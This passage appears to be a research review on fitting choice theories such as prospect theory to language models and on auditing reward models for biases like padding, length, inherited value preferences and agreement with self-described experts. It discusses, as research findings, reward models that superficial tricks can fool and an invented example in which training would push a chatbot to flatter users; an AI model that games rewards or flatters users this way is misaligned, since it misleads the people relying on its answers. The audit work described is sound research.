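When Ge and colleagues showed the models a history of past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, the fitted exponent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 48. An agent with that exponent would care almost only about the largest possible payoff. The theory's predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the model's choices, so it is more sensible to conclude that the theory failed than that the model is extremely risk-seeking.

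### Why loss aversion comes out near 1

*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* contains the most careful estimates of loss aversion (λ). The study used each of nine language models to simulate 30 participants, who each made 90 choices between a 50:50 gamble and a certain outcome, with amounts of up to £12. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59. For people, the classic estimate is 2.25, and a recent meta-analysis puts it at 1.96.

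Other studies used different tasks. Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, had two models play the roles of 400 fictional people and choose between a gamble and each of a series of guaranteed sums. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, offered a reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, bets with equal chances of a gain and a loss.

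| Study | Task | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 35 pairs of gambles, without calculating expected values | 0.01 to 4.00 |
| *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* | 50:50 gamble or a certain outcome | 0.88 to 1.59 |
| Liu and colleagues | Certain sums in place of a gamble, in the role of a fictional person | About 0.5 and 1.03 |
| Tak and colleagues | Accept or reject a 50:50 bet, after reasoning | Little sign of loss aversion |

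A model that calculates expected values should have a λ near 1, because it weighs a dollar lost the same as a dollar gained. In the psychophysics study, five of the nine models took the gamble on at least 94% of the trials where its expected value was higher than the certain outcome, and on at most 10% of the trials where it was lower. Even these models usually took the certain outcome when the two were equal, which is enough to push λ slightly above 1.

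The estimate of λ can also depend on how it is calculated. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) offers a bet that wins $6 or loses an amount that varies, and estimates λ from the largest loss the model accepts and the smallest it rejects. Suppose the losses rise in steps of $1 and the model follows expected value exactly. If it rejects the bet when the possible loss is also $6, its λ is the average of 6/5 and 6/6, or 1.10. If it accepts that bet, its λ is the average of 6/6 and 6/7, or 0.93. The first looks like mild loss aversion and the second like a mild preference for gambling, but the only difference is how the model handles a tie.

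In the study by Liu and colleagues, the prompt stated the gamble's expected value. OLMo-2-7B, the model with a λ of 1.03, also had exponents very close to 1, so it may have just used the number in the prompt. The λ of about 0.5 for Llama-3-8B may come from the fitting method. The published formula compares a utility with a sum of money without converting the utility back into dollars, so λ has to offset the exponent. With Llama's exponent of 1.12 for losses, a λ of 0.5 gives a $200 loss a value of −189, close to its face value, so the estimate is not evidence that Llama weights losses half as much as gains.

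When Tak and colleagues prompted Qwen3-4B to act afraid, it rejected every bet. Any sufficiently large λ fits that behaviour, so the data give a lower limit on λ but not an estimate.

The estimates therefore cluster around 1 for several reasons, and they don't show that language models have a mild form of human loss aversion. When a model follows expected value, λ is close to 1 and adds little to that description. Otherwise, λ often depends on the task, the wording or the limits of the search.

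### The reasons that language models give

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used a simpler theory and tested it more thoroughly. They had language models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, and name the attribute that mattered most. Each option was low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Neither option was better on all four.

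They fitted an additive theory to each model's choices:

log-odds of A over B = b_0 + Σ b_i × (level of attribute i in A − level in B)

Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety a weight of 0.8. If drug A is one level better on efficacy and drug B is two levels better on safety, the log-odds of choosing A are 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, and the model should choose A 40% of the time. Safety contributes most to B's lead, so according to the theory it is the main reason for choosing B.

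Across four model families, each with and without reasoning, the theory predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. Giving every attribute the same weight was 11% less accurate. When Freedman and Toni repeated a problem or changed the order of its options or attributes, two answers to it agreed only 73% of the time, so a rule that always gives the same answer to the same problem could match at most about 84% of the choices (the noise ceiling).

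The language model named the theory's main attribute only 61.0% of the time. This figure understates the agreement because it includes cases where the theory predicts the wrong choice. In those cases, the theory's main attribute favours the option that the language model rejected, so the language model is unlikely to name it. If it never does, the two match in about 76% of the other cases. Many of the remaining mismatches occurred when the theory's top two attributes contributed about equally. The named attribute differed from the theory's main attribute in 42% of those cases, compared with 11% of cases where one attribute clearly dominated.

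The stated reasons weren't arbitrary either. When the researchers replaced durability with something irrelevant, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, the models gave it as a reason in fewer than 1% of cases.

To test which attribute influenced the choice, Freedman and Toni took 314 cases in which the theory and the stated reason identified different attributes, and removed one attribute at a time from the prompt. Removing the theory's attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, and removing the one named in the stated reason changed it in 36%. Some of these choices would have changed anyway, because answers varied even when the problem stayed the same, so the named attributes may have had little influence.

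This is good evidence that a fitted theory can identify influences on a choice that the model's own explanation leaves out. It doesn't show that the explanation is fabricated, because the model had to name one attribute even when several had contributed, and the attribute the theory identified was also wrong in many cases.

### Do theories made for people suit machines?

Murthy and colleagues argue that theories of human behaviour are a natural benchmark for language models, which learn from text that people wrote. These theories also let researchers compare machines and people in the same terms. But they leave out influences that strongly affect some language models while hardly affecting people.

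Ge and colleagues found that the order of the options strongly affected conversational models, much more than it affected people, and prospect theory has no term for it. A general preference for one type of option can also affect a model's choices. In the psychophysics study, Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble on 32% of the trials where it was the better option and on 23% of those where it was the worse one. The best version of prospect theory predicted only 61.5% of the model's choices, and always predicting the certain outcome would have done better. The theory can explain caution only through the amounts and probabilities, so it cannot represent a model that mostly picks the certain outcome whatever the numbers are.

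Theories of human choice also assume that people have fairly stable values, which different questions can reveal. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* tested this by asking nine models how it would feel to win or lose various sums. When the models rated each sum separately, eight of them rated gains more strongly than equal losses overall, the reverse of loss aversion. When two of the models rated all the sums in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the money and the bias towards gains disappeared. A value fitted to a language model's answers therefore depends on how the questions were asked as well as on the model.

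Theories of human choice may be more complicated than necessary for reasoning models. For GPT-5-nano, an expected value model with a single parameter for consistency reached an R² of 0.767, and adding a curved utility function and loss aversion only raised it to 0.773. A version with separate curves for gains and losses reached 0.812, so the simpler models missed some structure other than loss aversion.

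Researchers may do better to start with a simple theory of the visible inputs, like the additive one, with terms for the order of the options and the wording of the prompt. They could then add a psychological term, such as loss aversion, only if it improves predictions on new problems. Murthy and colleagues go further and suggest developing new concepts for machines, since the goals that explain human politeness may not best describe a language model.

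## What have other methods shown about reward models?

Murthy and colleagues fitted their theory of polite speech to chatbots, not to the reward models that helped train them. Other groups have examined reward models directly, which is easier in one respect because a reward model scores every reply, so researchers don't have to infer its preferences from repeated choices. None of these groups fitted a psychological or economic theory to the scores, so their results show what such a theory would have to add. A useful audit would find biases nobody had thought of, measure how much weight each one has relative to qualities such as correctness, and predict the scores of untested replies.

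### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian and colleagues gave ten open reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They then recorded the score each model gave to every token in its vocabulary as a reply. A token is a word, part of a word or symbol that the model processes as one unit. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2. The scores give a complete ranking of each model's possible one-token answers.

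The rankings differed a lot, even between two models from the same developer. The model built on Gemma put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and words for violence and slurs at the bottom. The one built on Llama put "freedom" first and scored mostly fragments of computer code lowest. Both gave very low scores to some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama model. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mainly in rejected replies in the safety training data, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

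To compare the models with people, they used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two things and pick the one they rank higher. Its 12,515 users had made 1.8 million comparisons between more than 7,000 things. The researchers had the reward models score the same things as answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. τ averaged 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users. Ignoring ties, two models therefore put a random pair of things in the same order about 78% of the time, and a model and the users did so about 65% of the time.

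Some of the gaps between the users' and models' rankings were very large. "Universe" came first among the users and 320th on average among the models. "Human sexual activity" was 45th against 5,913th, and "Black people" about 203rd against 6,591st. But the users weren't a representative sample, and they saw pictures as well as words. The questions also differed. Someone can rank gravity above compassion because we couldn't live without gravity, and still find "gravity" an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A model's low score can reflect either a low value for the thing itself or a word that is a poor answer to the question.

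The same ambiguity affects a finding about framing. When the question was about the worst thing ever instead of the best, negative words scored higher, but many tokens scored badly on both questions and a few scored well on both. Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models don't treat "best" as the opposite of "worst", and they compare this to framing effects in people. But in the human experiments they cite, people either choose or cancel one of the same two holidays, so both questions concern the same decision. The reward models scored replies to two questions with different correct answers. A token can score similarly on both because it is a bad reply to either, like a fragment of code, or a tolerable reply to both, like "depends".

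They also report that common words score higher than rare ones. For the question about the best thing ever, the effect was significant in all ten models, but in only two after they controlled for how positive each word is. For the question about the worst thing ever, it was significant in eight models with the same control, so the evidence for a general bias toward common words is mixed.

The main limitation is that the replies are single words, which are unusual inputs for reward models trained on whole answers. A search for high-scoring longer replies produced similar patterns, but many of the replies it found were ungrammatical.

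### Values inherited from the base model

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much of the same team, tested whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was peculiar to two models. The researchers used the same ten reward models and two word lists from psychology. One list has 263 words about agency, which means pursuing one's own goals ("success", "skills"), or communion, which means forming relationships ("love", "friends"). The other has 2,040 words about authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. The researchers ranked the words as answers to 54 questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

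On the positive questions, models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, as it should if the rankings reflect values. The difference was moderate, a little over 0.4 standard deviations. Even the Llama models' top ten answers contained more communion words than agency words, 3.7 against 2.3 on average, while the Gemma models' top ten contained five communion words and no agency words.

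The results for the moral words are harder to interpret. Gemma models ranked words about loyalty and sanctity higher than Llama models did on both kinds of question. A model that valued loyalty more should rank words about it lower as answers to "the worst thing ever", so this difference may have more to do with the words than with the models' values.

The researchers then looked for the same contrast in the language models from which the reward models start. In theory, training with a reward r multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(βr) and rescales, where β sets the strength of the training. Given any two language models, one can therefore work backwards to the reward that would turn the first into the second:

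r(reply) = (1/β) × log(probability in second model / probability in first model) + constant

Very rare tokens can dominate this formula. If a junk token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the logarithm is 6.9, compared with 1.4 for a word that rises from 10% to 40%. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the logarithm by the average of the two probabilities, which gives 0.0000035 for the junk token and 0.35 for the word. On this measure, the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model is highest for "Freedom". "Love" ranks second to last among 85,517 tokens, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families.

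The best evidence comes from reward models trained for the study from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical preference data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models narrowed over the first third of training and then stayed open. With a different dataset, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons increased from 13,000 to 106,000, and it took roughly 100,000 to remove most of it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons, so that number isn't a general rule. Two reward models from another group differed strongly after more than 630,000, but their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to write and may preserve its values too.

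Both models learned from the same comparisons, so the gap that remained comes from the network, not from the labelers or the data. Someone who checked only the preference data would miss it. This agrees with what Murthy and colleagues found about starting models in chatbots. The study doesn't show how much the gap matters for ordinary replies. A reward model might score "freedom" above "love" and still rank nearly every pair of full answers by correctness.

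### Explanations tested by rewriting

Many audits start from a list of suspected biases. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured biases in five strong reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found biases towards the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order of answers. A simple linear correction to the network's internal activations reduced some of the biases but not others.

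A language model can also list possible biases. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had one propose biases and refine them over repeated rounds. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favours replies with redundant spacing or made-up content.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, went further and trained a language model to explain a given reward model's scores:

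1. GPT-4o reads 4,825 pairs of replies and describes what the higher-scoring reply in each pair does that may have earned the score. A smaller model, the explainer, learns to imitate these descriptions.
2. The explainer proposes several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs.
3. Another language model edits the replies. It adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring reply and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
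4. The reward model scores the edited replies. An explanation passes if the addition raised the score and the removal lowered it.
5. The explainer trains on the results, so that it produces more explanations of the kind that pass.

On new pairs, across three reward models, the trained explainer did best, but only 38% to 48% of its explanations passed both tests. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o's explanations and 19% to 23% for those from an older method with a fixed list of attributes. An edit with no systematic effect would be about equally likely to raise or lower the score, so it would pass both tests about a quarter of the time. The older method did worse than that, probably because explanations that couldn't be turned into an edit counted as failures.

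Some passes are also doubtful. For the question "Why can cattle fly?", the proposed explanation was that the reward model gives higher scores to replies that answer directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker reply raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0. But that reply had been muddled about whether cattle have wings, so the edit made it more accurate as well as more direct.

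He and colleagues also report a "preference prediction accuracy" of 82% to 92%. They gave a language model two replies and one explanation, asked which reply fitted the explanation better, and counted the answer as correct if that reply had the higher score. Because the explainer had already seen which reply scored higher when it wrote the explanation, this accuracy does not measure how well explanations predict scores on new inputs, despite its name. An accurate but irrelevant description, such as "mentions a farm", would do well on this test if only the higher-scoring reply mentioned one.

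The method's practical value is easier to judge, because the researchers used it to repair the reward models. They collected explanations from cases where a reward model disagreed with human judges and the explanation passed both tests. For one model, RM-Mistral-7B, this gave six biases:

- padding
- polished, expert-sounding language
- repeating the user's details back to them
- adding neighbouring topics
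- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

They then wrote these kinds of bias into rejected replies and trained the reward models to keep preferring the better reply. Half of the training data contained these biased replies, and half was ordinary. They also trained a control version of each model on the same amount of purely ordinary data. The table shows the scores on RewardHackBench, a test of whether superficial tricks fool a reward model.

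| Reward model | Before | Ordinary data | Targeted and ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |

Ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. On a second test of bias, the targeted data accounted for most of the gain in two of the three models. Scores on a test of general ability changed by less than two points. The explanations were therefore accurate enough to be useful, though more so for the two weaker reward models than for Skywork.

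### Looking at internal activations

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, adapted tools for studying the inside of language models to reward models. A reward model's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its final internal state, with fixed weights. That state is itself the sum of what each component of the network has added, so the score can be split exactly into contributions from the components. There were 64 components in the two models Nadaf studied, not counting the initial encoding of the text. In both models, the last layer contributed heavily in nearly every pair of replies.

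Nadaf then ran a causal test, ranking the components by how much interchange interventions from the rejected reply to the preferred one changed the score. This ranking didn't agree with the ranking by contribution, as it should have if the contributions identified the components that matter. The average rank correlation was −0.26 for a Skywork model and −0.03 for ArmoRM, and the highest of the six correlations was 0.13.

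Part of this disagreement is expected. Suppose an early layer detects that a reply is long, and a late layer responds by adding 2 points. The split attributes both points to the late layer, but disabling the early layer would remove them. The causal test is also imperfect. In one pair of replies, copying the activity of a first-layer component changed the score by 30 points, while the scores of preferred and rejected replies of that kind differed by only 6.4 points on average. A swap with such a large effect probably disrupted the whole calculation, in which case it is weak evidence of what the component normally does. Each correlation also comes from a single pair of replies. The result is a good reason not to treat contributions as causes, but it doesn't show which components cause a preference.

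Nadaf also looked for directions in the activations that correspond to concepts such as agreement, confidence and hedging. Adding any of six such directions to Skywork's activations raised the score almost linearly. Each slope is close to 2.9 times the direction's alignment with the final weights. Arithmetic alone would produce this pattern if the directions were added near the end of the network, where the score is just a weighted sum, so the result may not be evidence that the concepts themselves affect the score. Confidence and hedging also raise the score by similar amounts, which is odd because they are near opposites. The six directions may all reflect something more general, such as the presence of extra text.

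The library's tests for specific biases each used only one to three pairs of replies, so the finding that Skywork penalises confident wording while ArmoRM rewards it is tentative.

### Reward models built to be readable

Instead of explaining a finished reward model, one can build a model whose parts have names. Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks*, make the score a weighted sum of ten concepts, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety:

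r = Σ w_k(prompt) × c_k(prompt, reply)

One network estimates how strongly the reply shows each concept (c_k), and another sets each concept's weight (w_k) based on the prompt, so correctness could count for more in a maths question than in a request for a poem. The model is close in form to the additive theories in earlier sections, but networks produce both the scores and the weights.

The experiment can't show whether ten concepts are enough to explain human preferences. GPT-4o supplied the concept labels, and the researchers used a weighted combination of those same labels to determine the "preferred" reply in each pair. They compared ways of choosing which labels to collect but did not compare the model with an ordinary reward model, so it is unknown how much accuracy is lost by using only ten concepts.

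Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) derive the concepts from the network itself in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that re-expresses another network's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the list has 65,536 features, with at most 192 active for any reply. The score is the sum of the active features, each multiplied by a learned weight. GPT-4o names a feature by reading texts that activate it. One feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming. Changing the weights of features related to safety shifted the scores of the targeted replies and left others almost unchanged.

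Zhang and colleagues report that their model performs better than conventional reward models. However, its feature names may be unreliable. The autoencoder learned its features from the original language model, but the layers that feed into it changed during reward training, and nothing in that training keeps each feature tied to a single idea.

A more modest approach is to give an ordinary reward model some interpretable inputs. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) added four such inputs to the text: the reply's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and its similarity to the prompt. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, their best model's pairwise accuracy rose from 72% to 83%, and its AUC from 0.74 to 0.84. Adding just one input raised the AUC to 0.80 for toxicity, 0.79 for similarity, 0.77 for length and 0.76 for refusal.

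All four features describe text that the model already received as input, so the gain suggests that the text-only model had missed useful information. The gain doesn't show that the new model is easy to interpret, because most of the score still comes from an opaque summary of the text. The formula also lets that summary interact with the features, so the weight on length is not the full effect of length.

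None of these studies found that readability reduces accuracy, but only Zhang and colleagues compared a fully decomposed model with conventional ones. ArmoRM, which combines 19 separate quality scores, provides a little more evidence. It ranked among the top twenty on a public leaderboard in January 2025, and it was right on 94.2% of Nadaf's small set of test pairs, compared with 93.5% for the Skywork model.

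### How the methods compare

| Method | Finds a bias nobody had named? | Measures its size against other considerations? | Predicts scores on new replies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring every one-word answer | Yes | Only by rank among one-word answers | Not tested on ordinary replies |
| Word lists | Only within the listed values | Compares families of models, not considerations | No |
| RewardExplainer | Yes | No, the test uses only the direction of a change | No, it needs to know which reply scored higher |
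| reward-lens | No, someone chooses the concepts | Measures components of the network | No |
| Ten named concepts | No | Yes, with weights that vary by prompt | Yes |
| Sparse features | Possibly, if the names are right | Yes, across thousands of features | Yes |
| Four added features | No | Partly, because the features interact with the text | Yes, but mostly through the opaque part |

The last three predict scores because they are reward models themselves. Their weights explain only their own scores, so a company can't use them to read the preferences of a conventional reward model it already has. The methods that work on an existing reward model can provide evidence that it favours padding, but they can't measure how much padding would make up for a factual error. A fitted theory would have to put padding and factual errors on the same scale and then predict the scores of replies not used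 to fit it.

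## Could a fitted theory serve to audit a reward model?

No published study appears to have fitted a psychological or economic theory of choice to a reward model's scores. A few have come close.

The closest is a regression. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, took 160,800 pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and had GPT-4 Turbo mark each reply for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence. They then fitted this formula to the scores of a small open reward model:

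score = a constant for the prompt + Σ b_k × (1 if the reply has feature k, otherwise 0)

Harmlessness had a weight of 2.09, so a harmless reply should beat an otherwise identical harmful one 89% of the time. In an earlier version of the model, which had not yet learned from these data, the weight was −0.85. The formula has the same form as the additive theories in earlier sections. But the replies weren't written for this analysis, so their features tend to occur together. A single weight per feature also can't show that one feature matters more when another is present.

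In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used 84 features to predict how reliably a reward model agrees with human raters, not the scores it gives. The features and the datasets' records of users and chatbots accounted for 52% of the variation on unseen pairs in one dataset and 38% in another.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI searched for written rubrics that reproduce a reward model's preferences. One language model writes rubrics, another uses them to judge pairs of replies, and training favours the rubrics whose verdicts best match the reward model's. The rubrics agreed with the reward model on about 76% of new pairs. One describes concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", which identifies a trade-off between concreteness and accuracy but doesn't measure it. In another run, the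 rubrics at one stage gave explicit weights, such as 20% for accuracy. Later rubrics dropped most of the weights and agreed with the reward model more often. They were simpler to read, but the judging model now weighed the criteria against each other internally, where nobody can see how it does so.

Rubrics fitted to people's raw choices reached only about 64% accuracy. Sodhi and colleagues think rubrics fitted to the reward model do better because the model smooths out noise, which is also the argument for smoothed residuals. But if they measured accuracy as agreement with the reward model, as they do elsewhere, rubrics fitted to that model would have an advantage even without smoothing.

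Other researchers build a theory of choice into the reward model before training it. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) does this with prospect theory for robots that learn from human comparisons, and calls the approach underexplored.

### The steps of an audit

An audit based on a fitted theory could go like this:

1. Choose a trade-off to measure. "Does the model favour flattery?" is too vague, but "How much agreement with the user makes up for a factual error?" has a numerical answer.
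2. Write pairs of replies that differ only in the chosen attributes.
3. Score every reply and calculate the gap between the two replies to each prompt.
4. Fit a theory to the gaps, starting with an additive one.
5. Measure its fidelity on new prompts.
6. Look for a pattern in the largest residuals, add a term for it, and test the new theory on fresh pairs.
7. Show the same pairs to people and compare their choices with the reward model's predictions.

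Step 2 could follow Freedman and Toni, who gave chatbots only pairs of options that involved a real trade-off. Such pairs are harder to construct from written replies than from tables of low, medium and high ratings, partly because replies can also differ in length. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of sycophancy in Google's Gemini models, longer responses tended to get higher sycophancy ratings, and in two categories the correlation was above 0.5. The judges may have been reacting to length, or flattery may take more words. The study recommends holding length fixed by design.

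The style of the replies also matters. Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated replies from 21 chatbots. The strongest predictor of how well the reward models did was which chatbot had written each reply. An auditor should therefore have one writer or one language model produce all the replies. Having a language model edit existing replies may change their style. Other researchers devised a correction, mentioned by He and colleagues, which is to rewrite each reply twice so that both versions compared have been through the same process.

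Steps 3 and 4 are easier with a reward model than with people, because the gap between two scores directly gives the log-odds of a choice. But the gap still combines how much an attribute matters with how consistent the choices are, so ratios of weights, such as the weight on agreement divided by the weight on correctness, are safer for comparing two reward models.

For step 7, the original training labels aren't good enough. In 26% of pairs, Revel and colleagues' reward model gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model got wrong both before and after training on these data, compared with 86% of the pairs it got right both times. Many of the labels that the reward model got wrong both times may be mistakes, although the two models could also share a bias. New answers from several people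 per pair would help distinguish these possibilities.

Asking people what they value can't replace showing them the pairs. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 PRISM participants who had said how much seven attributes mattered to them before rating replies. Those who prioritised an attribute didn't give higher ratings to replies that scored higher on a text-based measure of it, but they did favour replies from chatbots that other participants perceived as strong on it. So an auditor should also check that readers perceive the "agreeable" replies as agreeable.

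### An invented example

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much a reward model favours agreement with the user. The prompts are factual questions, such as whether water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. Each prompt has four versions, in which the user guesses right or wrong and either claims to be an expert or doesn't. The auditor writes one correct and one wrong reply, matched for length and tone.

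In this invented reward model, correctness is worth 2.0 points. Agreeing with the user is worth 1.2 points, or 2.4 if the user claims expertise. The auditor sees only the scores.

A single prompt cannot separate correctness from agreement, because the correct reply must agree with a user who is right and disagree with one who is wrong. The auditor therefore needs both versions of the prompt. When the user claims no expertise, the correct reply scores 3.2 points higher than the incorrect one if the user is right and 0.8 points higher if the user is wrong. The value of correctness is the average of these gaps, 2.0, and the value of agreement is half their difference, 1.2.

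The table shows what happens when the auditor fits one weight for correctness and one for agreement to all four versions.

| User's guess | Claims expertise? | Lead of the correct reply | Lead predicted by the theory | Chance that the wrong reply wins | Chance predicted by the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | No | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4% | 2% |
| Right | Yes | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1% | 2% |
| Wrong | No | 0.8 | 0.2 | 31% | 45% |
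| Wrong | Yes | −0.4 | 0.2 | 60% | 45% |

The fitted weight on agreement is 1.8, midway between 1.2 and 2.4. The theory accounts for 90% of the variation in the gaps, and it predicts that a wrong but agreeable reply wins 45% of the time. But when a mistaken user claims expertise, such a reply wins 60% of the time. Training on these scores would push a chatbot to tell self-described experts what they already believe.

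The 1.8 is correct as an average. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proves that when features are independent, as they are in this balanced design, a summary built from each feature's average effect is the best possible additive one. But no additive summary can show that two features interact.

The residuals do show it. The theory's predictions are off by 0.6 points in every row, and the direction of the error depends on the user's guess and claim of expertise together. A separate term for expertise wouldn't help, because both replies answer the same prompt and the term would cancel out. The theory needs an extra weight on agreement that applies only when the user claims expertise, which makes it fit all four rows exactly.

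An auditor who looked only at percentages could miss half of the pattern, because the errors in the first two rows are less than 2 percentage points. The result also depends on the mix of prompts. If only one prompt in ten included a claim of expertise, the fitted weight would be 1.32 and the theory would account for 93% of the variation. The theory would look better overall, but its error on the expert prompts would rise from 0.6 to 1.08 points.

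The last step is to show the pairs to people. If they also choose the wrong reply 31% and 60% of the time, the reward model matches human choices on these prompts. If they choose it 31% of the time in both cases, the extra credit for agreeing with experts came from another source, such as a pattern in the training data or the language model the developers started from.

### What separate scores rule out

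A reward model's design determines some of an audit's results in advance. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, people's preferences depend on context and can be intransitive when the choice is complex. A model that scores each reply by itself cannot show either pattern, even if the people it learned from do.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a short reply to a funny one, 60% prefer the funny one to a detailed one, and 60% prefer the detailed one to the short one. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, because all three score differences would have to be positive, yet they must add up to zero. The best-fitting reward model gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. An auditor would conclude that people are indifferent, even though a majority prefers one reply in every pair.

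A judge that reads both replies together, such as a language model asked which one is better, can have intransitive preferences and show context effects. It can also favour whichever reply comes first, so auditors have to present each pair in both orders. Because it doesn't score each reply separately, auditors can't work out the results of comparisons they haven't run. Comparing every pair among 100 replies takes 100 scores from a reward model, but 4,950 comparisons from a judge, or 9,900 with both orders.

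The restriction applies only to competing replies, not to options described in the prompt. An auditor could test prospect theory by describing the sure $30 and the 80% chance of $45 in a prompt, then scoring one reply that recommends each. The reward model processes both options before it scores either reply, so its valuation of one can depend on the other, as the context-dependent network's could. A score lead of about 1.27 for recommending the sure sum would match the 78% of people who chose it. But raters may recommend more caution to a stranger than they show with their own money, so the fitted weight on losses would describe the advice they approve of.

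Ordinary scores also can't show whether either reply is good enough. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) addresses this by letting raters reject all the replies. The reward model learns an acceptability threshold for each prompt and scores replies relative to it, so a negative score marks a reply as unacceptable. An auditor could then test how large a factual error makes a reply unacceptable, as well as how large an error makes it worse than another reply.

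### Can an audit tell values from mistakes?

Suppose people do choose the wrong reply 60% of the time when it agrees with a self-described expert. Their choices would be the same whether they value deference to experts or care only about the truth and assume that the expert is right.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour.

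Several accounts therefore fit the 60% equally well:

| What people want | How they choose |
|---|---|
| True replies, but also deference to experts | They usually pick what they want |
| True replies only | They assume that a self-described expert is right |
| The exact opposite of the first row | They usually pick what they want least |
| Nothing | They follow a fixed habit |

More data of the same kind can't settle the matter. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, and even then the problem remains.

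Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account doesn't rule out the strange ones either. An account in which people want nothing is about as short as a description of their behaviour. A realistic account is longer, because it has to separate their values from their particular biases. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the length, so the third row is about as simple as the first. The argument depends partly on the language used to measure simplicity, but choosing a language to favour the realistic account would mean assuming the answer. They conclude that inferring values requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply.

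Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well people's biases can be learned under a few reasonable assumptions. One version assumed that people are close to optimal, which rules out the possibility that they want the opposite of what they pursue. The other assumed that researchers already know what people want in some tasks and can learn their biases from those tasks. Both assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks.

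Shah and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated agents that moved around a small grid and had biases such as overconfidence and short-sightedness. Learning the bias sometimes worked better than assuming the wrong one. But the neural network that learned how the agents planned was inaccurate, and its errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. The researchers recommend combining data with what is already known about human biases.

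Some earlier and later work does specify the biases. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) infers preferences, false beliefs and impatience together. A few actions often fit several explanations, so the method gives a probability for each. A bias can even help researchers infer preferences if they know its form. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so its path reveals nothing about them. An overoptimistic agent heads for the larger reward, so its path shows which reward is larger.

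Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, apply this approach to chatbots that play games about shared resources. Their model has weights for the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. It also has parameters for errors, including short-sighted planning, repeating the previous action and occasional random choices. It predicted new choices better than a version that assumed optimal planning, and a model fitted to one game predicted choices in the others to some extent.

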